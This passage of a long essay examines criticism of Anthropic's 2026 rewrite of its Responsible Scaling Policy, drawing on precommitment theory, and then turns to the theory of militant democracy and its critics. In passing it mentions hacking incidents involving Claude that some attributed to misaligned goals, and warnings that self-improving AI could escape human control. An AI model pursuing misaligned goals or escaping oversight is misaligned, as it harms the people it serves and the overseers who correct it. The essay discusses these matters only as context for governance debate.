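Their support has limits. They believe that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. Anthropic could also have promised more that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should by its own logic have been campaigning harder for regulation. Their comparison is also weakened because the incentive they describe under the escape clause remains. Marginal risk analysis still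 lets Anthropic make the same argument, though it now needs the approval of its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role.

Even Mowshowitz (2026), a severe critic, accepts part of the argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanks Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises, given that it was not going to keep them. He still holds that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future trust and coordination harder.

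Karnofsky's "given that" assumes the company would break its promise, and the people making that forecast are among those who decide whether it comes true. Candor is a good reason for a company to announce that it will break a promise, but it does not justify breaking it. On November 30, 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its latest model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "substantial" by industry standards, ABC News reported. He also said Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was not good enough by January. The delay does not directly contradict Karnofsky, who had predicted only that no company would slow down significantly because of a written policy, since Amodei presented it as a choice to hold Anthropic to a higher standard. But it does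 show that a company at the frontier can decide to slow down without its rivals agreeing first, which makes it harder to argue that a promise to do so was bound to be broken.

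## The case for keeping them

Even if every premise in the case for loosening restraints is true, Anthropic still told people it would do one thing and then did another, and some of those people say they had acted on what it said.

### What Anthropic told people

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the original policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Employees used stronger language, some of which Mowshowitz collected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy".

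Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast. He had gone to them with an older complaint, that Anthropic had pushed the frontier forward when many people in AI safety believed it had promised not to. By his account, the employees disputed that promise but said the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold them to it. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

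One reader who replied to Karnofsky's defense of the rewrite said the change broke a meaningful promise that many people had relied on, even in choosing careers. The reader had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments, which employees had defended as the heart of the policy.

Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. He had mostly seen people cite Hubinger's comment. Hubinger says they misread it, and that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Karnofsky could not recall coming across such assurances himself. He added that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally and would never have agreed to revise only its details.

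Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Habryka replies that a company with that much freedom should have said it "currently intended" to follow these rules rather than call them commitments.

Karnofsky's request for specifics is fair where careers are concerned, since anyone who took a job because of the pause commitment can say so. But people also relied on it in ways that are harder to document. Habryka thinks the policy gave employees a social license to work at Anthropic and reduced pressure from critics, but critics who held back would have left no record of it. Another person replying to Karnofsky's post guessed that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved to plans built around conditional commitments, with some people developing tests for whether the conditions had been met and others negotiating what would happen if they were. Others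 thought this too high, and someone from METR said that only two or three of its current staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. If the guess is even half right, the greatest harm from the broken promise was that a movement spent years on conditional promises when it could have campaigned for direct limits on AI.

Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says employees told him in 2022 to worry less because Anthropic would not push the frontier. When the company abandoned that position, the RSP became the new reason. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that predates the rewrite, accuses Anthropic's leaders of shifting their positions in this way and urges staff to demand answers, although some readers dispute its fairness.

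Almost nobody concludes that Anthropic should have kept the promise only because it had made it. Even Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right. These critics want Anthropic to face consequences for breaking the promise. Mowshowitz thinks it showed more integrity to break the commitments openly than to break them silently later or edit the policy just before a release. He still regards the experiment in voluntary self-government as over, and says that only statements of intent remain. In a follow-up post, he notes that Anthropic can also change the new policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust", which the company had just lost by breaking its commitments. Other developers may lose some trust too. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and outsiders now have more reason to regard those as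 revisable.

### Tying oneself to the mast

The image of the mast belongs to the theory of precommitment, which studies why someone might gain by giving up options in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a simple example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to get it for $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees this, he accepts $16,000.

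The bet works only because the buyer can't cancel it when the seller turns out to be stubborn. Schelling made a similar point about promises. A company benefits when others can sue it, because otherwise nobody would risk signing a contract with it.

If an AI developer could bind itself in this way to stop at a certain level of danger, a rival that also wanted to slow down could do so without fearing that the first company would pull ahead. But no outsider could enforce the 2023 RSP, and Anthropic could rewrite it, so the main penalty for breaking it was embarrassment. The current policy's promises about competitors are conditional, which Schelling's theory allows, but Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold, so a rival would be unwise to plan around them.

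Schelling was mainly interested in how binding yourself changes what other people do. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), studied how people protect themselves from their own later choices. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. Elster defined binding oneself as making one decision now to increase the chance of carrying out another later. He also required the first decision to set off some process in the outside world. A firm resolution to resist the song does not count, because the person who made it can also drop it.

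By this definition, the RSP was a weak form of self-binding. Publishing it created witnesses to the commitment, and the prospect of missing a public target got engineers to build real safeguards. However, the people who could hold Anthropic to the policy were exposed to the same temptation. Habryka says the employees who had assured him about the RSP are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and often billions.

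The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the general duty to pause when its leaders saw a real chance that it would soon apply. The rule had given the company a target to work toward, but Anthropic removed it before it could restrain the company. Hubinger had once predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

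### Rules written in ignorance

The main reply to the Ulysses comparison is that Ulysses knew what he was facing. The sorceress Circe had told him what the song did and how to survive it, and he knew the danger would end once the ship was out of earshot. Anthropic had no such guide in 2023, when it wrote rules for models several generations away. Binding rules written without that knowledge may keep a developer from avoiding dangers it didn't foresee. Karnofsky similarly argues that developers know too little to choose binding commitments well, and that Anthropic chose some of them badly. Mowshowitz is right that everyone who would rather not be bound says this, but that doesn't make Karnofsky wrong.

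The strength of this reply depends on what Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026. It found that its biology tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous, which was a fact about the hazard that it could not easily have known before. It also found that rivals would not wait and that pausing would be expensive, but this was foreseeable, since METR had raised the problem within a week of the first RSP. A company that rewrites its rules because keeping them is expensive is giving in to the pressure the rules were meant to withstand, as Ulysses feared he would.

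The distinction is blurry, because rivals' actions also affect how much good a lone pause would do. AI researcher davidad argues that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they could plausibly have been first steps toward an agreement among many parties, but that this is no longer plausible. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, endorsed the argument and wrote that the company had misjudged the political environment and was trying to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage now. Habryka objected that nobody can find this out by making firm commitments and then replacing them, because commitments that get replaced are not firm.

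Not knowing which rules will be needed is also a better argument against fixing a rule's content than against binding oneself at all. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster lists delay among the ways people bind themselves. Anthropic could have kept the right to rewrite any part of its policy but required a year's notice before weaker rules took effect. It could then have revised its rules as it learned, without being able to drop one in the middle of a close race. A year may be too long in a field that moves this fast, and an outdated rule could do harm in the meantime, but even three months would have given governments and employees time to respond. Anthropic published the new policy on the day it announced the change.

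### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Amodei answers such doubts by pointing to Anthropic's record, which he says includes many costly choices made for safety. He gave this answer in October 2026, after a dispute over a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress and that someone leaked to the press. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) said the bill would arguably make it even harder, legally, to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law and that parts of it could be improved. According to Constantin, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote on October 19 that this was "still not really engaging with the heart" of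 the issue.

Calvin listed nine things, which Mowshowitz reproduces, to show what kind of company Anthropic had become. Four are about speed: Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, it has deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, it spends heavily on accelerating AI research internally, and Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. The two about rules are the rewrite of the RSP and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that Calvin considers weaker, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. The other three, about candor and lobbying, are the draft bill, the remark about safety from second place, and a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic attributed hacking incidents involving Claude to a misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals.

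Amodei replied two days later. He wrote that something would be wrong if companies the size of Anthropic did not face harsh criticism "basically every day". He then gave his own list of nine choices from the past year. Besides the biological safeguards, it included:

- support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically risky
- support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China
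- a clash with the US Department of War
- a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund
- the slow release of its Mythos models, which Anthropic had in February but did not make generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks

Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use Mythos. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of its several-month lead over its rivals by waiting. He described the items about speed on Calvin's list as ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow down.

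Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot and does not think any of them was a scheme, though he believes other considerations forced several of them. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will give up money for safety when they judge it worthwhile. Even if none were forced, though, they don't quite address Calvin's complaint about the RSP, which was that outsiders now have only that judgment to rely on. The Mythos delay comes closest to the old duty to pause, but it held back a release, whereas the old duty could also have stopped training.

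Still, a record of this kind may have value even to a critic of broken promises. In April, Mowshowitz wrote that he saw more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promising to take one later, and he gave Anthropic credit for its clash with the Department of War. He also promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

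The training delay that Amodei announced on November 30 is the closest thing so far to such a pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if they welcomed the delay, then the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when restraint made its shares fall.

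### Racing as the harm

Some critics think the argument about promises starts too late, because no company should be in a position to decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, takes this view in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". Similarly, under METR's original escape clause, a developer was supposed to try intensive advocacy before scaling up alongside reckless rivals.

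Others argue that even a careful company makes the race worse by joining it. If several developers each reason that someone will build powerful AI anyway, each gives the others more reason to believe it. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, so he and these critics disagree mainly about how large the effect is compared with the benefits. The critics gained evidence in November, when ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The finding measures Anthropic's own pace but does not show how much faster other developers moved because of it, which is the harder part of the claim to establish.

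On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first", and that it used safety branding to court investors and staff even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), only that it "joined" the coalition. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) later wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

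Anthropic announced the February 2026 rewrite and Karnofsky defended it at great length, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had told investors that same month that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

### Only public law can hold

If competition wears down every voluntary restraint, the obvious remedy is a restraint that no company can rewrite. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, chaired by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter in which it asked all AI developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading developer paused. By October 2025, the institute was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely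 and the public strongly supported building it. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most capable general systems.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, similarly distrusts self-regulation but puts less emphasis on extinction. In *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), it and two other advocacy groups argued for clear legal prohibitions and for requiring companies to prove that their systems are not harmful. On this view, a safety framework gets the burden of proof backwards because the developer designs the tests and judges the results.

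Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this distrust to Amodei. He agrees with much of Amodei's diagnosis of the race and is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks any emerging technology "bends toward money" unless regulation changes the incentives, so he asks why the industry should police itself at all.

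Anthropic does not argue that self-regulation is enough. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in AI companies, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. According to Nolan, he suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try only 14 days on its own. This difference supports the critics' case for law, since by Amodei's own figures a law could require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic will try voluntarily.

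The developers' strongest objection is that the law these critics want does not exist and may not pass in time. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, a defender of the new RSP wrote that he had seen almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs. Another participant replied that political will depends partly on what AI companies say. He argued that politicians would change their view of what they could do if Amodei declared that a pause was possible and desirable, and that competition was forcing Anthropic to give up protections people need. Amodei has moved partway toward this by asking for speed limits, but he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

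### Where the critics disagree

The critics agree about Anthropic but about little else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, wrote that he would feel betrayed by the rewrite if he had ever had any confidence in the policy. In his view, the people who relied on it made a mistake and are partly to blame. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he thinks it would have been wrong to stop over the RSP, because it would have looked as if the company had sabotaged itself with a careless promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

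The critics disagree more about remedies. Those who signed the November statement include the leaders of PauseAI; Guillaume Verdon, who under the name Beff Jezos helped found a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Thomas Wolf, whose company, Hugging Face, hosts AI models that anyone can download. Critics who mainly fear concentrated power may want more companies to have frontier models, but those who fear losing control of AI would think this makes the race worse. A treaty to halt frontier training would satisfy PauseAI but defeat Verdon's purpose. The statement does not call for a treaty, a pause or the return of Anthropic's old policy.

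## Militant democracy: the theory and its critics

Scholars of democracy have long debated whether people may set aside part of a principle to protect the rest of it. Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political freedoms of those who would use them to abolish it. The restrictions can apply to people who have broken no ordinary criminal law. For example, a government might dissolve a party that has so far only campaigned and won seats, because of what the party would do with power. Critics argue that a state that does this has already given up some of what it meant to protect.

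### Fascism as a technique

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, named the doctrine in the 1930s. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (Loewenstein, 1937), he asked why fascist movements had arisen in countries with so little in common. He ruled out thwarted national ambition, because France and Belgium had none. He also ruled out poverty alone, because Belgium had little acute misery, yet its fascists, the Rexists, had won more than 10% of the vote in 1936.

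He saw two possibilities left. Fascism might be a great spiritual movement, like the liberalism that had swept away absolute monarchy, and then resistance was pointless. Or it might be only a method of gaining and keeping power. Loewenstein was sure it was a method. Mussolini had marched on Rome before he had a program, and Franco was fighting for power in Spain without offering much of one. Democrats could study a method and counter it. He described how it worked:

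1. The fascists register as a party and stay within the law, so the authorities must give them the same rights as anyone else. Proportional representation helps them into parliament.
2. They use their newspapers, meetings and seats to discredit the democratic order and obstruct the government until nothing works.
3. They build up their leaders' bodyguards and the stewards at their meetings into a uniformed private army. It frightens opponents and binds members far more tightly than an ordinary party can.
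4. When the state acts against them, they present themselves as martyrs.
5. Once resistance is weak enough, they drop the pretense of legality and seize power. Governments usually react too late, and the fear of civil war paralyzes them.

The method depended on democrats keeping their own rules. Loewenstein called the mechanism of democracy "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city".

Loewenstein's cautionary example was Germany's Weimar Republic, which Hitler had brought down four years earlier. After the murder of the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, parliament passed a law to protect the Republic, but Bavaria openly defied it and the courts weakened it. A national ban on political uniforms in 1932 lasted less than two months. Loewenstein concluded that the Republic "foundered on its own concepts of constitutional legality". Some of his evidence, though, suggests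 a problem with enforcement. Many of the judges, officials and army officers who should have upheld the Republic's protective laws sympathized with its enemies, and stricter laws would have depended on the same people.

### Fire with fire

Loewenstein wanted democracies to counter each fascist tactic with a law that disabled it. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (Loewenstein, 1937) surveys such laws in 11 European democracies and sorts them into 14 groups. Several dealt with force or preparation for it: treason, private party armies and illegal weapons. Others targeted propaganda by restricting political uniforms, provocative marches, incitement against racial or religious groups, insults to republican institutions, praise for political criminals, and agitation from abroad. Lawmakers also tried to keep extremists out of the army and the civil service, to stop them from abusing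 parliamentary procedure, and to set up a political police. The most comprehensive measure was a ban on subversive movements.

Loewenstein most admired Czechoslovakia. A 1933 law let the government dissolve any party whose activity, in its opinion, was "apt to endanger" the republic's unity, safety or democratic form. Membership was enough to establish guilt, and members lost their seats and public offices, although a high court had the final say on whether a ban was legal. Nazi sympathizers in the German minority regrouped as a new party, which won the support of almost 70% of the German population in 1935. Loewenstein still counted the law as a success because the new party obeyed it scrupulously, though he admitted that it could not make these people loyal. In 1938, Hitler used the party's demands as a pretext for taking the border regions, which no domestic law could have prevented.

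Finland supports his case better. Its parliament outlawed communist parties under pressure from the Lapua movement, a nationalist and semi-fascist group. When the Lapuans took up arms in 1932, the president used the same laws against them, and the country remained a democracy.

Loewenstein justified suspending rights by comparing the struggle against fascism to war. Democracies had adopted autocratic methods during the First World War, he argued, with few serious objections. Fascists had now declared war on democracy, so governments could suspend fundamental rights for a time, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". "Fire is fought with fire," he wrote. He was willing to call the result "authoritarian" democracy, in which liberal-minded men would apply disciplined authority for the sake of human dignity and freedom, at least during a transition.

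It is unclear how such a transition would end, because Loewenstein gave no test for deciding that the fascist danger had passed, whereas a war ends with a surrender or a treaty. He praised Estonia, where President Konstantin Päts had used emergency powers against a fascist movement and then governed through a single party. Loewenstein thought this suspension of constitutional government was clearly meant to be temporary, but free competition between parties had still not returned when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

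Loewenstein also had to explain why bans would work. Germany had outlawed socialist organizations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back stronger. He replied that socialism was an idea and ideas do not die, whereas fascism was only a technique. This is hard to accept, because he had himself listed beliefs that fascists in different countries shared, including hatred of communism, antisemitism and extreme nationalism. If fascists meant what they said, the history of failed bans he cited applies to them too.

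Karl Popper later put the case more carefully, in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His paradox of tolerance is that a society that tolerates the intolerant without limit will be destroyed, and tolerance with it. He thought it most unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as people could answer them with arguments and public opinion kept them in check. But he claimed a right to suppress them by force if necessary, because their followers might refuse to listen to argument and reply with fists or pistols. Popper therefore cared less about what people believed than about whether they would argue for it peacefully, but he did not say who should judge that or how.

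### Kelsen's refusal

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist of Jewish origin, understood the danger as well as Loewenstein did. In 1932, the year before the Nazis forced him out of his university post in Cologne, he published the essay "Verteidigung der Demokratie" ("Defense of Democracy"). Baume and Ragazzoni (2026) translate its central passages in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*. Kelsen called democracy the form of government that defends itself least against its opponents, because it must give a movement that aims to destroy it the same chance as any other. Yet he allowed no exception. A democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority, he wrote, "has stopped being a democracy". As a supporter of democracy, one had to remain "faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking", and hope that liberty would rise again.

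This followed from Kelsen's theory of democracy. He thought nobody could prove which political values are right, so the state must give every political opinion equal regard. The fairest rule was therefore to follow the majority, because then the fewest people live under laws they reject. He expected majorities to compromise with minorities, and open debate to make compromise easier.

Baume and Ragazzoni find gaps in this reasoning. Some minorities, such as linguistic or religious ones, can never expect to win, so a majority has little reason to compromise with them. Some conflicts over ultimate values allow no compromise. Kelsen's tolerance also depends on distinguishing between expressing opinions and acting on them, which he admitted was hard.

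Kelsen thought the state could forbid all use of force while leaving the peaceful expression of antidemocratic ideas alone. He could therefore have accepted much of Loewenstein's catalog, including the laws on treason, private armies and weapons, but he would have rejected bans on peaceful parties and most of the limits on speech about the republic.

So Kelsen's refusal might have done less harm in Germany than the usual story suggests. The political theorists Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman, writing in *Militant Democracy and Its Critics* (Malkopoulou and Kirshner, 2019), point out that the Nazis rose with the help of widespread intimidation and political violence, not through democratic procedures alone. They never won a majority of the votes in a free election. A government that followed Kelsen could have prosecuted the violence.

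The refusal does the most harm when a party's leaders are patient, obeying the law until they control the police and the courts, and only then ending real elections. The harm falls on those who voted against the party and on later generations, who had no vote. Kelsen's own theory gives these people grounds for complaint. He held that the minority must have a full opportunity to become the majority, because it may turn out to be right. A majority that abolishes elections takes that opportunity away.

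Kelsen could answer that nobody can enforce such a limit against a determined majority without ruling over the people. That is a good reason to doubt that a court could rescue a country whose citizens have permanently turned against democracy, though a much weaker reason to let a party with a third of the vote prepare to shut everyone else out. His argument therefore limits the doctrine, since no one can save self-government by permanently overruling most of the people, but it does not refute the case for acting against a dangerous minority.

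### Who counts as an enemy

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman are among the few recent theorists to side with Kelsen. In "What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?" (2017), they argue that no neutral standard can identify democracy's enemies. They begin with the boundary problem: a group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote. They think excluding someone from democratic competition is a decision about who belongs. No democratic procedure can make it and no earlier rule can cover it, so whoever makes it acts arbitrarily.

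Some critics link militant democracy to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist and later Nazi who held that a sovereign may suspend the law in an emergency. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, considers Loewenstein's closeness to Schmitt overstated, because the two men had very different ideas of what the state should protect. Either way, Schmitt's reputation does not determine whether the argument about boundaries is sound.

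Alexander Kirshner, a political theorist at Duke University, replies that this argument proves either too much or too little. In his chapter of the 2019 volume, he first supposes that there is no principled answer to the question of who belongs. Every democracy would then already be arbitrary, and excluding some antidemocrats would make it no worse. The same logic implies that the United States became no more democratic when Black citizens in the South gained the vote in practice.

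Kirshner then supposes that only some cases are clear, so officials can act on principle in those. Black Americans were citizens, they had to obey the law, and officials counted them when drawing electoral districts, so states that kept them from voting plainly wronged them. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 put changes to voting rules in some parts of the country under federal control. Kirshner regards it as a militant measure because it stopped elected politicians from using the political process to do something they wanted, although it took away nobody's vote.

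Excluding a party is also different from excluding a person. Kjartan Koch Mikalsen, a philosopher writing in the Blog of the APA's *Democratic Self-Defense* (2025), cites the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller to argue that stripping people of all their political rights comes close to doing the antidemocrats' work for them, whereas a state that bans a party can still recognize its members as citizens with legitimate claims. They can vote, join another party or campaign on other issues. If so, Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman are wrong to assume that a party ban must change who belongs to the political community.

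Baume and Ragazzoni's own reply is less convincing. They cite a 2020 referendum in which Swiss voters extended a law against racism to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. The vote shows that a democratic procedure can draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable speech, but not that the majority drew it on principle, which is what people whose speech was ruled unacceptable would want to know.

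Malkopoulou and Norman have a version of the objection that avoids the boundary problem. They accept that militant measures need not expel anyone from the political community, but they object to giving a government discretion over its opponents' political rights. In the republican tradition of political thought, people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A government therefore dominates its opponents from the day it acquires this discretion, however well it behaves.

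Checks on a government's power partly answer this concern, though its good intentions do not. Kirshner points to public hearings, access to courts and the right to appeal, which make it harder for an official to act at will. A state also does not avoid domination by doing nothing, because citizens whom an antidemocratic party has driven from the polls live at someone else's mercy too.

The objection defeats the form of the doctrine that Loewenstein often reported. Lawmakers in the 1930s usually avoided defining a subversive party and left the decision to the government, sometimes with no appeal to a court. The objection is much weaker against a law that defines in advance what conduct it forbids and that independent judges apply. Judges would still face hard cases, but they also face them in fraud and negligence law, and few people conclude that every verdict there is arbitrary.

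### Powers in the wrong hands

A dishonest government can abuse even a clear law. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman warn that whoever holds power can use measures of exclusion against ordinary opponents, and so end up "doing the work of the enemies of democracy for them".

Loewenstein had already described such a case. In May 1933, the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, outlawed subversive movements of all kinds, including the Nazis and the Communists, in what looked like an evenhanded defense of the republic. Nine months later, he crushed the Socialists, who were intensely loyal to constitutional government, and set up a one-party state. He had been governing by decree under an emergency law from the First World War. Loewenstein condemned this, but he praised the use of decrees and party bans in Estonia and Czechoslovakia. His own judgment later proved unreliable too. In *Democratising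 militant democracy?*, the political theorist Patrick Nitzschner notes that Loewenstein praised the militancy of autocratic governments in Latin America in the 1940s.

Established democracies have misused such ideas as well. e-flux conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarizes an article by Udi Greenberg, who found that the doctrine influenced the US government during the Second World War. The government held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin American citizens in preventive detention, choosing the Japanese Americans for their ancestry rather than their conduct.

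A more recent example is ambiguous. In March 2026, Henning Schäckelhoff reported in The Loop, a political science blog, that Germany's domestic intelligence agency is most likely to label regional branches of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) extremist where the party wins the most votes. This could mean that officials are protecting other parties from a competitor. It could also mean that the agency watches most closely where an extremist party has the best chance of gaining power, or that the AfD's most radical branches are also its most popular.

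Kirshner replies that critics count only the abuses that come from using these powers. Officials can't be trusted to use them only for good reasons, but they may also have bad reasons for declining to use them. For much of its history, the US Supreme Court held that judges could not decide whether a state's political system was properly republican, even when the system's purpose was to keep Black people from taking part. Judges who thought there was no principled way to intervene left an antidemocratic system in place. Kirshner adds that Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman give no evidence that countries without militant laws suffer fewer abuses. This is true, but American history does not settle the question for other countries. Kirshner partly concedes this when he says that the effect could vary from place to place.

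The risk probably depends on how much power a would-be autocrat already has. If he controls both parliament and the courts, he can pass whatever repressive laws he likes, so existing militant laws make little difference. They are most dangerous when he controls the government but not yet the legislature, because they may let him remove his rivals before he can pass new laws. Dollfuss used an old emergency law in roughly this way.

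Capture is therefore a decisive objection where the government chooses the targets and can count on judges to obey it. Where courts are independent, it is a reason to limit the doctrine rather than reject it. People who ask for a restriction should not decide on it, and they should have to prove their case in public. Restrictions should also expire unless a court renews them, which would have required regular review of Estonia's "temporary" suspension of party politics.

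### Treating symptoms

Other critics agree that extremists are a danger but think militant democrats misunderstand what produces them. Malkopoulou and Norman, in *The Politics of Militant Democracy*, complain that the doctrine's dominance has silenced other views of what causes extremism and how to remedy it. In their chapter in the 2019 volume, they trace extremism to groups who see no way to press their economic and social demands through the political system. They would defend democracy with greater equality and wider participation. They also think the doctrine is fundamentally elitist because it rests on distrust of what ordinary voters will do.

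They take this approach partly from the Danish constitutional lawyer Alf Ross. In *Why Democracy?*, written soon after the Nazi occupation of Denmark, Ross argued that fascism had attracted young people because democracy had come to seem banal. He wanted an education that would make citizens "propaganda-proof" and an economy equal enough to remove many of the conflicts that extremists exploit. They also draw on the German jurist Hermann Heller. Malkopoulou (2022), in *Hermann Heller on Democratic Self-Defence*, writes that Heller saw an autocratic logic in restricting people's right to participate in the name of liberty.

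Mikalsen finds some empirical support for the social approach in studies showing that trust in democratic institutions declines as inequality rises, and that concentrated wealth brings disproportionate influence over lawmaking. He adds that by the time a country is considering militant measures, things have already gone too far. The measures may also make matters worse. Populist leaders win votes by setting the people against an elite they call corrupt, and when that elite bans their party, it seems to prove them right. The political scientist Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser calls the harm a democracy does to itself in self-defence "democratic self-injury", as distinct from the self-destruction that militant democrats fear.

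Some theorists hope that political competition will moderate extremists if the state leaves them alone. Nancy Rosenblum argues that parties gradually become more democratic as they learn to follow electoral rules. Studies of Spanish communists after Franco and of European anti-immigration parties give her argument some support. Malkopoulou and Norman find it plausible but warn that this approach could backfire, because taking part in mainstream politics gives extremists a platform and makes their claims seem normal.

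Critics call the social approach elitist too, since it seems to treat some citizens' opinions as mere products of their circumstances. Mikalsen answers that everyone can be swayed in ways that bypass reason, so asking what makes a whole society easier to sway insults nobody. The weak link between hardship and extremism is a more serious problem. Loewenstein had noted the rise of the Rexists in a country with little acute misery. Inequality might still have mattered there, but a government could reduce poverty considerably and still face an extremist party.

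Redistribution and education also take years, while a private army can threaten an election next month, so it makes sense to act against an immediate danger even if its causes remain. This objection therefore does not defeat the doctrine, but it limits what anyone should expect from it. Loewenstein conceded that laws alone would not remove the causes of fascism, and thought no human effort could. A government that bans a party without addressing why people voted for it may soon face the same voters under another party's name, as Czechoslovakia did. Before it bans anything, it should also ask whether the ban will win the extremists more support than it takes away.

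### Kirshner's self-limiting version

Kirshner accepts much of this criticism but still defends a form of militant democracy. In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), he rejects the idea that societies must behave undemocratically to save democracy. Duke Today (2013) quotes him as writing that societies must "steadfastly defend the rights" of both democrats and antidemocrats.

His argument starts with why political participation matters. People who share in decisions have equal standing with their fellow citizens and can see the laws that bind them as partly their own work. Someone who despises democracy has these interests as much as anyone else, so a person's claim to participate does not depend on approving of the system.

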